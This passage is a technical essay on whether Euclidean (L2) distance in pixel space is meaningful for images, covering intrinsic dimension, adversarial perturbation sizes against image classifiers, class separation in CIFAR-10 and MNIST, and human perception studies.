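Other methods give similar answers. Aumüller and Ceccarello (2019), in *The Role of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality in Benchmarking Nearest Neighbor Search*, applied a closely related formula to the 100 nearest neighbours of each image. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) measured how the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as a dataset grows. For N images, this distance should be proportional to N^(−1/d). Salvatore and colleagues used only the two nearest neighbours. Two are enough, as *A Neural Scaling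 Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) explains, because the share of points whose second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first falls like x^(−d), so the slope on a logarithmic plot gives d.

| Images | Pixel values | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST | 784 | 14 | Aumüller and Ceccarello |
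| MNIST | 784 | about 15 | *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 35 | *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* |
| CIFAR-10, single classes | 3,072 | about 20 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |
| LSUN | 150,528 | about 45 | Salvatore and colleagues |

These numbers are probably too low. Salvatore and colleagues note that the two-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the number of images grows exponentially with the dimension, and they treat their results as lower bounds. For 50,000 CIFAR-sized images of static, the method would give an estimate of a few hundred instead of 3,072. But that is still more than ten times the estimates for CIFAR-10 photographs, so the bias can't explain why the estimates for photographs are so low.

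Within a CIFAR-10 class, the intrinsic dimension is about twice the participation ratio. This is unsurprising because a direction with 1% of the variance barely affects the participation ratio but can matter a lot to the distance between images that are already close.

Distances can also be equal when the intrinsic dimension is low. In a set of black images that each have one white pixel in a different place, two numbers, the row and the column, describe each image completely. But every pair of greyscale images in the set is exactly √2 apart, whether the white pixels are adjacent or in opposite corners. The participation ratio is n − 1, which correctly indicates that there is no contrast between distances. This doesn't happen with real photographs because most of their variance is in large patches that overlap from one image to another.

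Aumüller and Ceccarello studied how quickly software can find nearest neighbours. Searches took longer for images with a higher local dimension, but the programs they tested could still find nearly all the true neighbours in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size. The two datasets were equally easy to search, although clothing is considerably harder to classify than digits. Finding an image's nearest neighbours evidently doesn't guarantee that they share its label.

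### Why the number of pixels is the wrong variable

Replacing every pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels multiplies every L2 distance by b, so the ratios between distances and the relative contrast stay the same. The variance along each principal direction grows by a factor of b², which cancels out of the participation ratio. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images sevenfold to 224×224, as described earlier, therefore raises the dimension from 3,072 to 150,528 without making any two distances more nearly equal.

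Taking the same photographs with a better camera is slightly different, because it adds real detail. But each photograph approaches a fixed continuous picture as the resolution rises, and the RMS difference between two photographs approaches the difference between those pictures. The relative variance of distances therefore approaches a value above zero, unless all the pictures are equally far apart. So the condition in Beyer and colleagues' theorem fails for photographs of ever higher resolution, even though the dimension grows without limit.

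Pixel count also seems to have little effect on how many training images a neural network needs. Pope and colleagues enlarged artificial dog pictures from 16×16 up to 256×256 by duplicating pixels, and a network needed about as many training images as before to tell two breeds apart. The network needed more when they raised the intrinsic dimension at a fixed image size.

The shuffle that Radovanović and colleagues used in their study of hubs removes the correlations between pixels while keeping the number of pixels fixed. Applied to CIFAR-10, it would give each pixel the value at the same position in another random photograph, chosen separately for each pixel. Every pixel would keep its variance, so the mean squared distance would not change. But the participation ratio would rise to nearly 3,072, and the spread of distances would fall from roughly 22% of the mean to around 1%. The distances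 would therefore become nearly equal without any change in dimension.

In practice, extra pixels would make distances more equal by adding noise, but it would take a lot of noise to make them nearly equal. Adding independent noise to CIFAR-10 images, with as much total variance as the images, raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 40. This halves the spread of distances to about 11%, which is still far more than in static.

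Takaeda built artificial data of this kind to test programs that draw high-dimensional data as flat maps (*A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity*, 2026). Each of the 1,000 points has 768 values, which are repeated noisy measurements of only about ten hidden quantities, with the noise as strong as the signal. Takaeda writes that "no curse of dimensionality operates" in these data, by construction, because the signal adds up across columns while the noise averages out.

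One of the datasets has seven clusters, and its histogram of distances has a separate first hump for pairs within a cluster. The pairs to the left of the valley after that hump made up 14.2% of all pairs, which matched the true share of within-cluster pairs. Seven clusters of equal size would put about one pair in seven within a cluster in any number of dimensions, so Takaeda's explanation, distance concentration, isn't needed to account for the small share.

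The benchmark also has a version without redundancy, in which three columns carry the signal and the rest are noise. *Discovering a sparse set of pairwise discriminating features in high dimensional data* (2019) gives a formula for the correlation, in such cases, between squared distances in the informative columns and squared distances over all columns. It is the standard deviation of the first divided by that of the second. For 768 Gaussian columns of equal variance, three of them informative, the correlation is √(3/768), or 0.06. For ten equally strong quantities spread over all 768 columns, with noise of the same total strength, a similar calculation gives 0.98. So with the same number of columns, noise can either barely change the ranking of distances or almost destroy it.

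A ranking by distance can stay accurate even when distances do concentrate. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, derived conditions under which the nearest neighbours in noisy data are still likely to be the true ones. They also found a threshold beyond which neighbours become random. In their experiments, common dimension-reduction methods stopped recovering the underlying structure at this threshold.

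### Recent claims that dimension makes L2 unusable

Papers still cite dimension as a reason not to compare high-dimensional data by distance. Peng, Gui and Wu (2024), in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, conclude that nearest-neighbour search becomes meaningless as dimension increases. They also report that features become more redundant and that variance concentrates in a few directions, which is what keeps distances between photographs from becoming nearly equal.

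Lopez Fune found that the relative spread of distances declines in the same way for Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and concluded that this concentration is a property of high-dimensional geometry that doesn't depend on statistical assumptions. But these four cases differ in how each coordinate is distributed. The predicted decline they follow comes from adding up coordinates that are assumed to be independent, and the pixels in a photograph are not independent.

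Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) make the argument about images specifically in *DEFUSE*. Their system looks for backdoors in image encoders, which are networks that summarise a picture as a list of features. A backdoored encoder gives misleading features for any picture containing an attacker's hidden trigger. DEFUSE generates a new picture from the features and checks whether it resembles the original. In the supplement, they advise against using L1 or L2 for that check, saying that these "lose sensitivity in high-dimensional spaces". To support this, they cite a theorem that the length of a vector of n independent standard normal values, divided by √n, tends to 1 as n grows.

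The theorem is correct, and it implies that two independent images of Gaussian noise are almost always about √(2n) apart. It implies nothing about photographs, whose pixel values are far from independent. It also doesn't fit the task, because a picture and its reconstruction are not independent draws, and a good reconstruction should be much closer to the original than a random picture is. If the argument worked, it would also count against the measure that Chen and colleagues prefer, which is the cosine similarity between features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. Lopez Fune shows that cosine similarities between random vectors concentrate too.

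Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that L2 depends too much on brightness and texture. They ranked 150,000 captioned web images by L2 reconstruction error and by DINOv2 similarity. The L2 errors were largest for pictures with strong contrast, text, logos and clutter, and smallest for smooth scenes. Simple statistics of brightness and texture explained 50% of the variation in L2 error, but only 7% of that in DINOv2 similarity.

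They also tested how well each measure detects backdoors, using the probability that a random backdoored image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across three attacks, L2 scored between 0.61 and 0.74, and DINOv2 between 0.90 and 0.997. L2 is clearly worse than DINOv2, but it beats guessing, so it carries some information about the backdoor.

The main text of *DEFUSE* gives a better reason for avoiding L2: similar pictures can be far apart in pixel space when the viewpoint or layout differs. This problem does not depend on the number of dimensions, since shifting the black and white stripes by one pixel produces the largest possible L2 distance in an image of any size.

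## How far is an adversarial image from its original, compared with other images?

An adversarial image is much closer to its original than separate photographs are to each other. Distances between separate photographs vary by roughly a fifth of their average.

### Distances in CIFAR-10 and MNIST

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked a small CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained to resist attacks. The network misclassified 60% of the test images when the attack could change each pixel value by up to one grey level, and 99% when it could change each value by up to four. (Both figures include images the network misclassified without any attack.) The L2 distance from the original is at most 0.22 for one grey level and 0.87 for four. The smallest successful L2 changes are probably smaller, since this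 attack limited the largest change to any value and did not minimize the L2 distance.

More accurate networks are fragile too. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained one that classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly. An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) reduced its accuracy to 0%.

*Adversarial Frontiers* includes tests of a network trained only to withstand changes to a limited number of pixels. When attacks could change each test image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5, this network classified 0.9% of the images correctly. Networks trained against L2 attacks did far better. The best of them classified 77.1% correctly, which means the attacks found no successful change of 0.5 or less for those images.

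In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the distance between the two closest training images with different labels and the distance between the two farthest with the same label. Risse and colleagues measured the distance from each of 10,000 images per dataset to the nearest image with a different label.

Programmers normalise CIFAR-10 using standard deviations of about 0.247, 0.243 and 0.262 for its three colour channels, and these give a typical distance between two images. The mean squared distance between two random images is twice the sum of the variances, or 2 × 1,024 × (0.247² + 0.243² + 0.262²) ≈ 386. The square root is 19.7, and the mean distance is slightly lower, at about 19. For MNIST, the variances of the 784 pixels add up to about 53, so a typical distance is about 10.

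| Images compared | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original and adversarial version, undefended network | at most 0.22 for 60% of images, at most 0.87 for 99% | about 1.7 |
| Original and adversarial version, best network trained against L2 attacks | over 0.5 for 77% of images | – |
| Usual L2 budget | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Closest two training images with different labels | 2.83 | 2.40 |
| An image and the nearest one with another label | 3.61 to 18.57 | 3.03 to 10.18 |
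| Two images picked at random | about 19 | about 10 |
| Farthest two training images with the same label (range over classes) | 46.2 to 51.7 | 13.9 to 16.2 |
| All-black and all-white image | 55.4 | 28 |

The MNIST figure of 1.7 is the one from Szegedy and colleagues in 2013.

Nine in ten pairs of CIFAR-10 images have different labels, so a typical between-class distance is also about 19. The typical within-class distance, averaged over the classes, can't be larger than the overall one. It is probably not much smaller, because the average images of the ten classes are rather similar blurs.

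The farthest pairs with the same label are almost as far apart as two images can be. At a distance of 51.7, nearly every pixel value must be close to 0 in one image and close to 1 in the other. That is roughly the difference between a small object on a black background and a small object on a white one.

A change of 0.22 is enough to make the undefended network misclassify most CIFAR-10 images, and two random images are more than 80 times that far apart. By the triangle inequality, an adversarial image within 0.5 of its original is at least 2.3 from every training image with a different label, which is more than four times its distance from the original. Images with the same label can be closer, since a few photographs in the dataset are near-copies of one another.

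In high dimensions, distance concentration makes independent random images nearly equally far apart. It doesn't make an adversarial image as far from its original as from other images, because the adversarial image is made by altering the original. For example, CIFAR-sized images of random static are about 22.6 apart, so a copy of one altered by a distance of 0.5 would be about 45 times closer to its original than to any of the others.

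On MNIST, an average adversarial change of 1.7 is about 70% of the distance between the two closest digits with different labels. If an attacker moved one of those digits by 1.7 towards the other, the result would be nearer to the other digit than to the original. So adversarial changes are tiny compared with the differences between classes in CIFAR-10, but much less so in MNIST.

An ordinary network also mislabels images close to the original in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest L2 change that altered the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary, where the label changes, grew slowly, mostly over the first few directions. For an ordinary network, the changes became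 noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away, and the changes became noticeable at about the twentieth.

Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of these 50 directions. The boundary was usually not much farther away along a mixture than along the individual directions, with some exceptions. Fifty directions are still a small share of the 3,072 dimensions in the image space.

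### Larger images

Dividing the L2 distance by √n gives the RMS difference, which is easier to compare across images of different sizes. The table below uses photographs from STL-10 (ten classes of 96×96 images), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 64×64 images) and, for the adversarial figures, ImageNet at 224×224.

| Images compared | L2 distance | RMS difference, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Original and adversarial version, AlexNet (average) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
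| Usual ImageNet L2 budget | 3 | 2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, an image and the nearest one with another label | 5.24 to 47.49 | 12 to 109 |
| STL-10, closest two training images with different labels | 15.25 | 23 |
| STL-10, farthest two training images with the same label | 104 to 145 | 160 to 222 |

The pattern is the same as in CIFAR-10, where the closest two images with different labels have an RMS difference of 13 grey levels. But defences against L2 attacks seem weaker on large images. Of the ten ImageNet networks in *Adversarial Frontiers*, all trained against L∞ attacks, the best classified 31.3% of images correctly under L2 attacks with a budget of 3. It misclassified the rest either before the attack or after an RMS change of two grey levels.

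### Separated classes

Robustly trained networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks. Some researchers had concluded that this trade-off was inevitable. It would be inevitable if the classes were so close together that no boundary could stay far enough from the images on both sides. Yang and colleagues tested whether the classes are that close by measuring class separation, the smallest distance between any two images with different labels.

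They used exact nearest-neighbour search in L∞, first within the training set and then from each test image to the training set. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. For comparison, they repeated the measurements with random labels on the same images.

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Separation, training set | Separation, test to training | Training separation ÷ budget | Training separation with random labels |
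|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 | 0.000 |

Yang and colleagues say the separation is three to seven times the usual perturbation budget. That range leaves out Restricted ImageNet, where the budget was unusually small and the ratio was 36.

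They first removed a handful of images. In SVHN, one picture appeared twice, once labelled as a one and once as a five, and another image was noisy and plainly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet contained three duplicated pictures, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. Removing a few bad labels from tens of thousands of images seems reasonable, but without it the separation of both datasets would be zero or close to it, because a single duplicate with two labels is enough to reduce it that far.

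*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) reports almost the same separation for CIFAR-10, 0.2118, with the training and test sets combined. It uses half of that, or 27 grey levels, as the largest random change to each value at which a classifier could in principle make no additional errors.

Half the separation is the limit because the balls around two neighbouring images with different labels could overlap if they were any larger. Yang and colleagues proved for any norm that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within this limit. Suppose that any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier gives every input the label of the nearest of these images. Each original image is nearest to itself, so it is labelled correctly. If an attacker moves it by less than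 r, it is still less than r from the original and more than r from every image with a different label, so its label doesn't change.

For L2 distances between CIFAR-10 training images, r is about 1.4, nearly three times the budget of 0.5. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.74, which is more than r, but it still can't make two differently labelled images identical. Any two such images differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, and changing both by 8/255 closes only 0.06 of that gap.

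Risse and colleagues also argue that researchers should judge budgets against the distances between classes. They say a classifier must start trading accuracy for robustness when the budget reaches the smallest of these distances, but by Yang and colleagues' argument, the conflict starts at half that distance. The difference matters for one of Risse and colleagues' datasets, a collection of German traffic signs at the same 32×32 size as CIFAR-10. Its closest differently labelled images are only 0.90 apart in L2, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could turn both into the same picture, even though that budget leaves plenty of room between the classes of CIFAR-10.

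The proof requires the distance between complete classes, which include every image that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. A larger sample tends to contain closer pairs. In L2, Risse and colleagues found a separation of 3.61 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Park and colleagues found 2.83 among 50,000. For MNIST, the separation fell from 3.03 among 10,000 digits to 2.40 among 60,000.

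The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images N, so at intrinsic dimension d the smallest distance should shrink roughly like N^(−2/d). If d = 20, this crude extrapolation implies that reducing the smallest distance from 2.83 to 1.0, where two balls of radius 0.5 touch, would take about 33,000 times as many images, or more than a billion. The estimate relies on a single closest pair and assumes there is no true gap between the classes. Still, it supports Yang and colleagues' view that such close pairs, if they exist, are too rare to affect accuracy on these test sets.

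### Neighbours with the wrong label

Park and colleagues object that separation is not enough, because if the images of a class lie far apart, a new image can be closer to a training image from another class than to any from its own. They therefore propose a second condition, clustering, which limits the distance between any two images of the same class. They call a dataset aligned if the largest distance within a class is smaller than the smallest distance between classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier is then always right, because every training image with the correct label is closer to the new image than any with a wrong label.

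None of the datasets is aligned in pixel space. In CIFAR-10, the farthest pairs within a class are 46 to 52 apart, but the closest images with different labels are 2.83 apart.

Alignment is a much stricter condition than a nearest-neighbour classifier needs, because it compares the largest within-class distance with the smallest between-class distance. The classifier is right whenever the closest training image has the correct label, however far away the rest of the class is. MNIST is far from aligned, with same-digit pairs up to 16.2 apart and a separation of 2.40, but a nearest-neighbour classifier using L2 distance still labels 96.9% of test digits correctly.

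The accuracies, which come from an appendix, are better evidence for Park and colleagues' concern than the alignment test is. A table in the main text mislabels the L∞ error rates as accuracy, so it lists 81.8% for CIFAR-10 when the true accuracy is 18.2%.

| Dataset | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 96.9% | 78.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.6% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 10% |
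| CIFAR-100 | 19.8% | 17.6% | 4.5% | 1% |
| STL-10 | 31.7% | 28.0% | 11.3% | 10% |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. On all three sets of photographs, labeling each test image by its nearest training image in L2 distance works better than guessing, so the ranking contains some information about the label. But for almost two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image belongs to a different class. The same method labels 92.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when it compares features inside a trained network instead of pixels.

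Separation predicts these accuracies poorly. STL-10 has a wider separation than CIFAR-10 (23 grey levels RMS against 13) but a lower accuracy. CIFAR-100 has an L2 separation of zero because it contains identical images with different labels, yet its accuracy is more than 17 times that of guessing. (Park and colleagues list its L∞ separation as 0.067, which can't be right if two of the images are identical.) L∞, the norm in which Yang and colleagues measured separation, gives the worst neighbours in every row.

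Yang and colleagues' experiment with random labels also suggests that CIFAR-10 images of the same class are not usually much closer together than other images. The average L∞ distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with real labels and 0.476 with random labels. If images of the same class were usually much closer, random labels would have clearly lowered this average, because some of the close images would have had different labels. On MNIST the average did fall, from 0.990 to 0.902.

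The smallest distance behaved differently, dropping in CIFAR-10 from 0.212 to 0.125 with random labels, so the closest pairs of images do share a label. Yang and colleagues cite this drop as evidence that images of the same class are closer together. That seems right for the closest pairs, but the averages suggest it is barely true of typical pairs.

A small adversarial change leaves an image close to its original but can reorder its other neighbours. Suppose a photograph of a cat is 8.0 from the nearest training image of a cat and 8.2 from the nearest one of a dog, and those two training images are 10 apart. The points equally far from both form a flat boundary, and the photograph is (8.2² − 8.0²) / (2 × 10), or about 0.16, from it. An attacker who moves the photograph just across the boundary makes the dog its nearest neighbour, although the altered photograph is still about 0.16 from the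 original and about 8 from both training images. A nearest-neighbour classifier may therefore withstand any change of up to 1.4 to a training image and still misclassify a new image after a much smaller change.

### What follows for classifiers

An undefended CIFAR-10 network can mislabel an image at a distance of 0.22 from the original, although the nearest image of another class is more than ten times as far away. The network's decision boundary is much closer to the original than it needs to be to separate the classes in the dataset, so overlap between those classes can't explain the error.

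An adversarial image can be very close to its original partly because the network's output changes steeply. For each test image, Yang and colleagues estimated the largest ratio of the change in a network's output to the L∞ change in the image, among nearby images. This ratio averaged 426 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and between 13 and 28 for networks trained with adversarial training or two related methods.

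Park and colleagues conclude from the lack of alignment that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is built into pixel space. That doesn't follow, because low nearest-neighbour accuracy shows only that one rule works badly on pixels. The ordinary network also started from pixels, and it classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. To show that the trade-off is unavoidable, they would need an argument that covers every classifier.

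Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out an unavoidable trade-off only if the complete classes are separated, and it gives little information about whether anyone can find the classifier. When the CIFAR-10 training images are given random labels, the closest differently labelled images are still 0.125 apart, twice the 0.062 that a budget of 0.031 requires. So there is a rule that fits all 50,000 random labels and is robust around every training image, but it would do no better than guessing on new images. The same is true of MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Separation by itself shows that a robust boundary can fit between the images, whatever the labels mean.

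To check that real networks can represent such a boundary, Yang and colleagues trained some with access to the test images and their labels. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached 100% accuracy on unaltered test images and 99.99% under attack. Given that access, the result shows only that a standard network is flexible enough to represent the boundary.

Robustness is hard to carry over to new images. When Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without the test images, the network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to a related training method. This narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on attacked images from 43 to 26 percentage points, but test accuracy rose by only about 4 points, to 52%.

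Theory gives reasons to expect robustness to need more data, even when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies two classes that a flat boundary can separate with a distance of at least r on each side. A standard method, which picks the boundary farthest from both classes, has an error rate that falls like 1/n with n training examples in any dimension, as long as the classes are not too spread out compared with the gap between them. But for every learning method, there is a distribution of this kind on which the robust error at radius r is at least proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions.

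Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the dependence on dimension disappears when the clear distance is greater than r. If it is r + γ, there is a method whose robust error at radius r is at most proportional to Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the largest distance between any two examples.

The L2 distances in CIFAR-10 show roughly how much separation that requires. Suppose, optimistically, that a flat boundary could separate two classes with a distance of 1.4 on each side. With a budget of 0.5, γ would be about 0.9. Δ would be at least 52 for the most spread-out class, so Δ²/γ² would be at least about 3,200, which is no better than the 3,072 dimensions it replaces. This is only an illustration, because real CIFAR-10 classes need a curved boundary and the formulas leave out constants. But it suggests that a separation several times the budget can still be small for learning, because the images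 within each class are spread over much larger distances.

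## Do images at a small Euclidean distance look alike to people?

L2 distance measures visual similarity only if images that look alike are close together and images that are close together look alike. In Sharif and colleagues' terms, a small distance must be both necessary and sufficient for similarity. If it isn't necessary, an attacker can find harmless-looking changes outside the ball, and a defence trained only on the ball won't cover them. If it isn't sufficient, some changes inside the ball alter what people see, and a network trained to ignore those changes will classify some images differently from people.

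"Looking alike" can mean that people can't tell two images apart, or that they would give both the same label. As a change to an image grows, people usually notice it well before it affects the label they choose. The norm-bounded threat model requires only that this label stay the same.

### Alike but far apart

Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it a distance of 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77 (slightly less if parts of the image are already almost white). That is more than five times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, and nearly the distance between the two closest training images with different labels, 2.83. But the picture only gets brighter by about 13 grey levels out of 255, which is hard to spot without the original next to it.

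The slightly rotated and shifted photographs of a dog and a horse mentioned earlier are at least 15.83 from their originals in L2 distance. Two random CIFAR-10 images are typically about 19 apart, so by this measure the altered photographs are almost as far from their originals as a random image would be. L2 compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, and a small rotation puts different content in nearly every position. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each photograph. A neural network labelled the altered dog a cat and the altered horse a truck, so an attacker has good reason to use changes that fall outside the L2 ball.

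Wang and Bovik give similar examples with a portrait of Einstein. Small shifts, rotations and a slight zoom produced mean squared errors of 577 to 873, or RMS changes of 24 to 30 grey levels, but barely reduced the visible quality.

Ordinary photo editing can move an image even farther. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) applied three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting to ImageNet photographs of animals. The tools moved the photographs by average L2 distances of 26, 43 and 106. For comparison, two different ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. None of the three tools had a significant effect on how often people named the right animal.

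Two images can therefore look alike even when the L2 distance between them is large, and few researchers would claim otherwise. Whether a small distance guarantees that they look alike is a harder question, and the answer depends on how small the distance is.

### One distance, many appearances

Images at the same Euclidean (L2) distance from an original can look very different to people. Wang and Bovik altered a portrait of Einstein in six ways, each at almost the same distance from the original, with mean squared errors between 306 and 313. Raising the brightness hardly harmed the picture, while blurring it or compressing it heavily did obvious damage. In another example, they made one copy of an image by adding 20 grey levels to every pixel, and a second by randomly adding or subtracting 20 at each pixel. Both copies are the same distance from the original, but the first is a brighter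 picture and the second is covered in noise.

They also searched the sphere automatically, starting from a noisy version of an image and moving along the sphere in whichever direction most improved or worsened a score designed to reflect perceived quality. The best and worst images they reached looked very different in quality, although both were as far from the original as the noisy image was.

A small calculation shows how much can fit into one distance. Changing k pixels by an amount c in all three colours moves an image by c√(3k). At the distance of 2.77 from the brightness example, an attacker working on a CIFAR-10 image could do any of the following:

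- brighten the whole picture by 13 grey levels
- add noise of plus or minus 13 grey levels everywhere
- change ten pixels by half the brightness range, which is enough to draw a short dark line or an eye

With a budget of 0.5, the same ten-pixel line could differ from its background by only about 23 grey levels. In a 224×224 photograph, an L2 budget of 3 can change 12 pixels by half the range, and a budget of 30 can change 1,200 pixels by that amount, enough to fill a square about 35 pixels wide.

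*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) compared two kinds of change to CIFAR-10 images, both at a distance of about 16. One was random noise. The other was optimised to turn the picture into coloured speckle while a network still labelled it correctly. A second network, trained separately, recognised 49% of the images with the optimised change but only about 15% of those with noise. This second network was a stand-in for human viewers, and Borji's human pilot had five participants, too few to compare the two kinds of change. The rotated dog is roughly as far from its original as these images are from theirs, yet it is still plainly a dog.

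### When people notice a change

Sen and colleagues measured how large a change has to be before people see it. They applied ten kinds of change to each of three 299×299 photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. Of the 68 people who enrolled, Sen and colleagues kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks.

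If L2 distance matched perception, people would stop at about the same distance whatever the change. For the macaw, the median was 4.1 when the change came from a standard adversarial attack. It was 17.3, more than four times as far, when every pixel value moved by an equal amount towards mid-grey, which lowers the contrast of the picture. (Sen and colleagues give these distances as 1,049 and 4,402 on the 0–255 scale.)

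Other comparisons rule out every Lp norm, not just L2, as a measure of visibility. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by equal amounts, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under any Lp norm. But the median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 grey levels and the one around the eyes at 37.

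Changing more of a picture can make the change harder to see. In the panda photograph, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 grey levels per value, but needed 9.5 when the change covered the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change easier to notice. The L3 norm fitted the results best among the measures they tried, though it still varied a lot from one kind of change to another.

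Participants in this experiment could look back at the original, which makes small changes easier to detect. A person who sees only the altered picture would probably miss many of them. The experiment used only three photographs, so the exact thresholds may not apply to others, but a fourfold difference within one photograph suggests that L2 is a poor measure of visibility.

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, describe a mathematical way to find the most and least visible directions. Suppose a model of early vision turns an image x into a list of responses f(x), each with the same amount of random noise. A small change δ then shifts the responses by a squared distance of about

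δᵀJδ, where J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x).

The eigenvectors of J with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the directions that shift the responses most and least. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the smallest detectable change is proportional to 1/√λ. If human vision compared images by L2 distance between pixels, J would be the identity matrix, and a change of a given size would be equally visible in every direction. Otherwise, the just-visible changes form an ellipsoid around the image instead of a sphere, and its shape can differ between images.

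Berardino and colleagues used several models to predict the most and least noticeable changes of a given Euclidean size for each of six photographs. They then measured how strong each change had to be for people to detect it 75% of the time, using groups of 10 and 19 observers. Simple models of early vision that divide each response by the brightness or contrast nearby predicted best. A large network trained to recognise objects did worse, particularly in its deeper layers.

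Dividing by local contrast would also explain one of Wang and Bovik's examples. They added noise of equal strength across a whole photograph, and the noise looked severe on a face but was almost invisible in textured areas.

### When people change the label

People can notice that an image has changed and still see the same object in it. Sharif and colleagues directly tested how people label images, with 399 online participants in three studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. In each study, one group labelled unaltered images, another labelled adversarial images made only to fool a network, and a third labelled images made to mislead both the network and people. No participant saw two versions of an image side by side.

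The L2 study had 99 participants and used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. It compared two kinds of altered image, both at a Euclidean distance of exactly 6 from the original and both able to fool a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. For one kind, the attack started from an image on the sphere that was structurally similar to the original, and for the other, it started from a dissimilar one.

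| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that matched the original label. In the L2 study, the fall from 93% to 89% was not statistically significant, but the fall to 57% was. Participants were also much less confident about the images made to mislead them. Sharif and colleagues conclude that an L2 distance of 6 can be harmless or harmful depending on the change.

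The MNIST result is the most striking because a member of the team edited those digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels in each. A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another. An automatic attack changed slightly more pixels on average, but people still read the digits it altered correctly.

An L2 distance of 6 is very large for CIFAR-10. It is 12 times the distance usually allowed in adversarial attacks and more than twice the distance between the closest training images with different labels, so it must be enough to change the true label of at least some images. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no established limit, and they acknowledge that it might be impossible to fool people at smaller distances. CIFAR-10 photographs are also so small that people mislabelled 7% of the unaltered ones.

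Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a similar test on 224×224 photographs. They followed a network's gradients to find a change of limited L2 length that would move the network's output away from the correct label. They did this with an ordinary network and with three networks adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

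Changes guided by the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, even at a budget of 30. When the network trained at a budget of 3 guided the changes, about 90% of people's answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched the original category.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo also tried to make people see a particular animal. At a budget of 30, participants chose the intended animal 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. Blending the photograph with a random picture of the intended animal, within the same budget, had no such effect.

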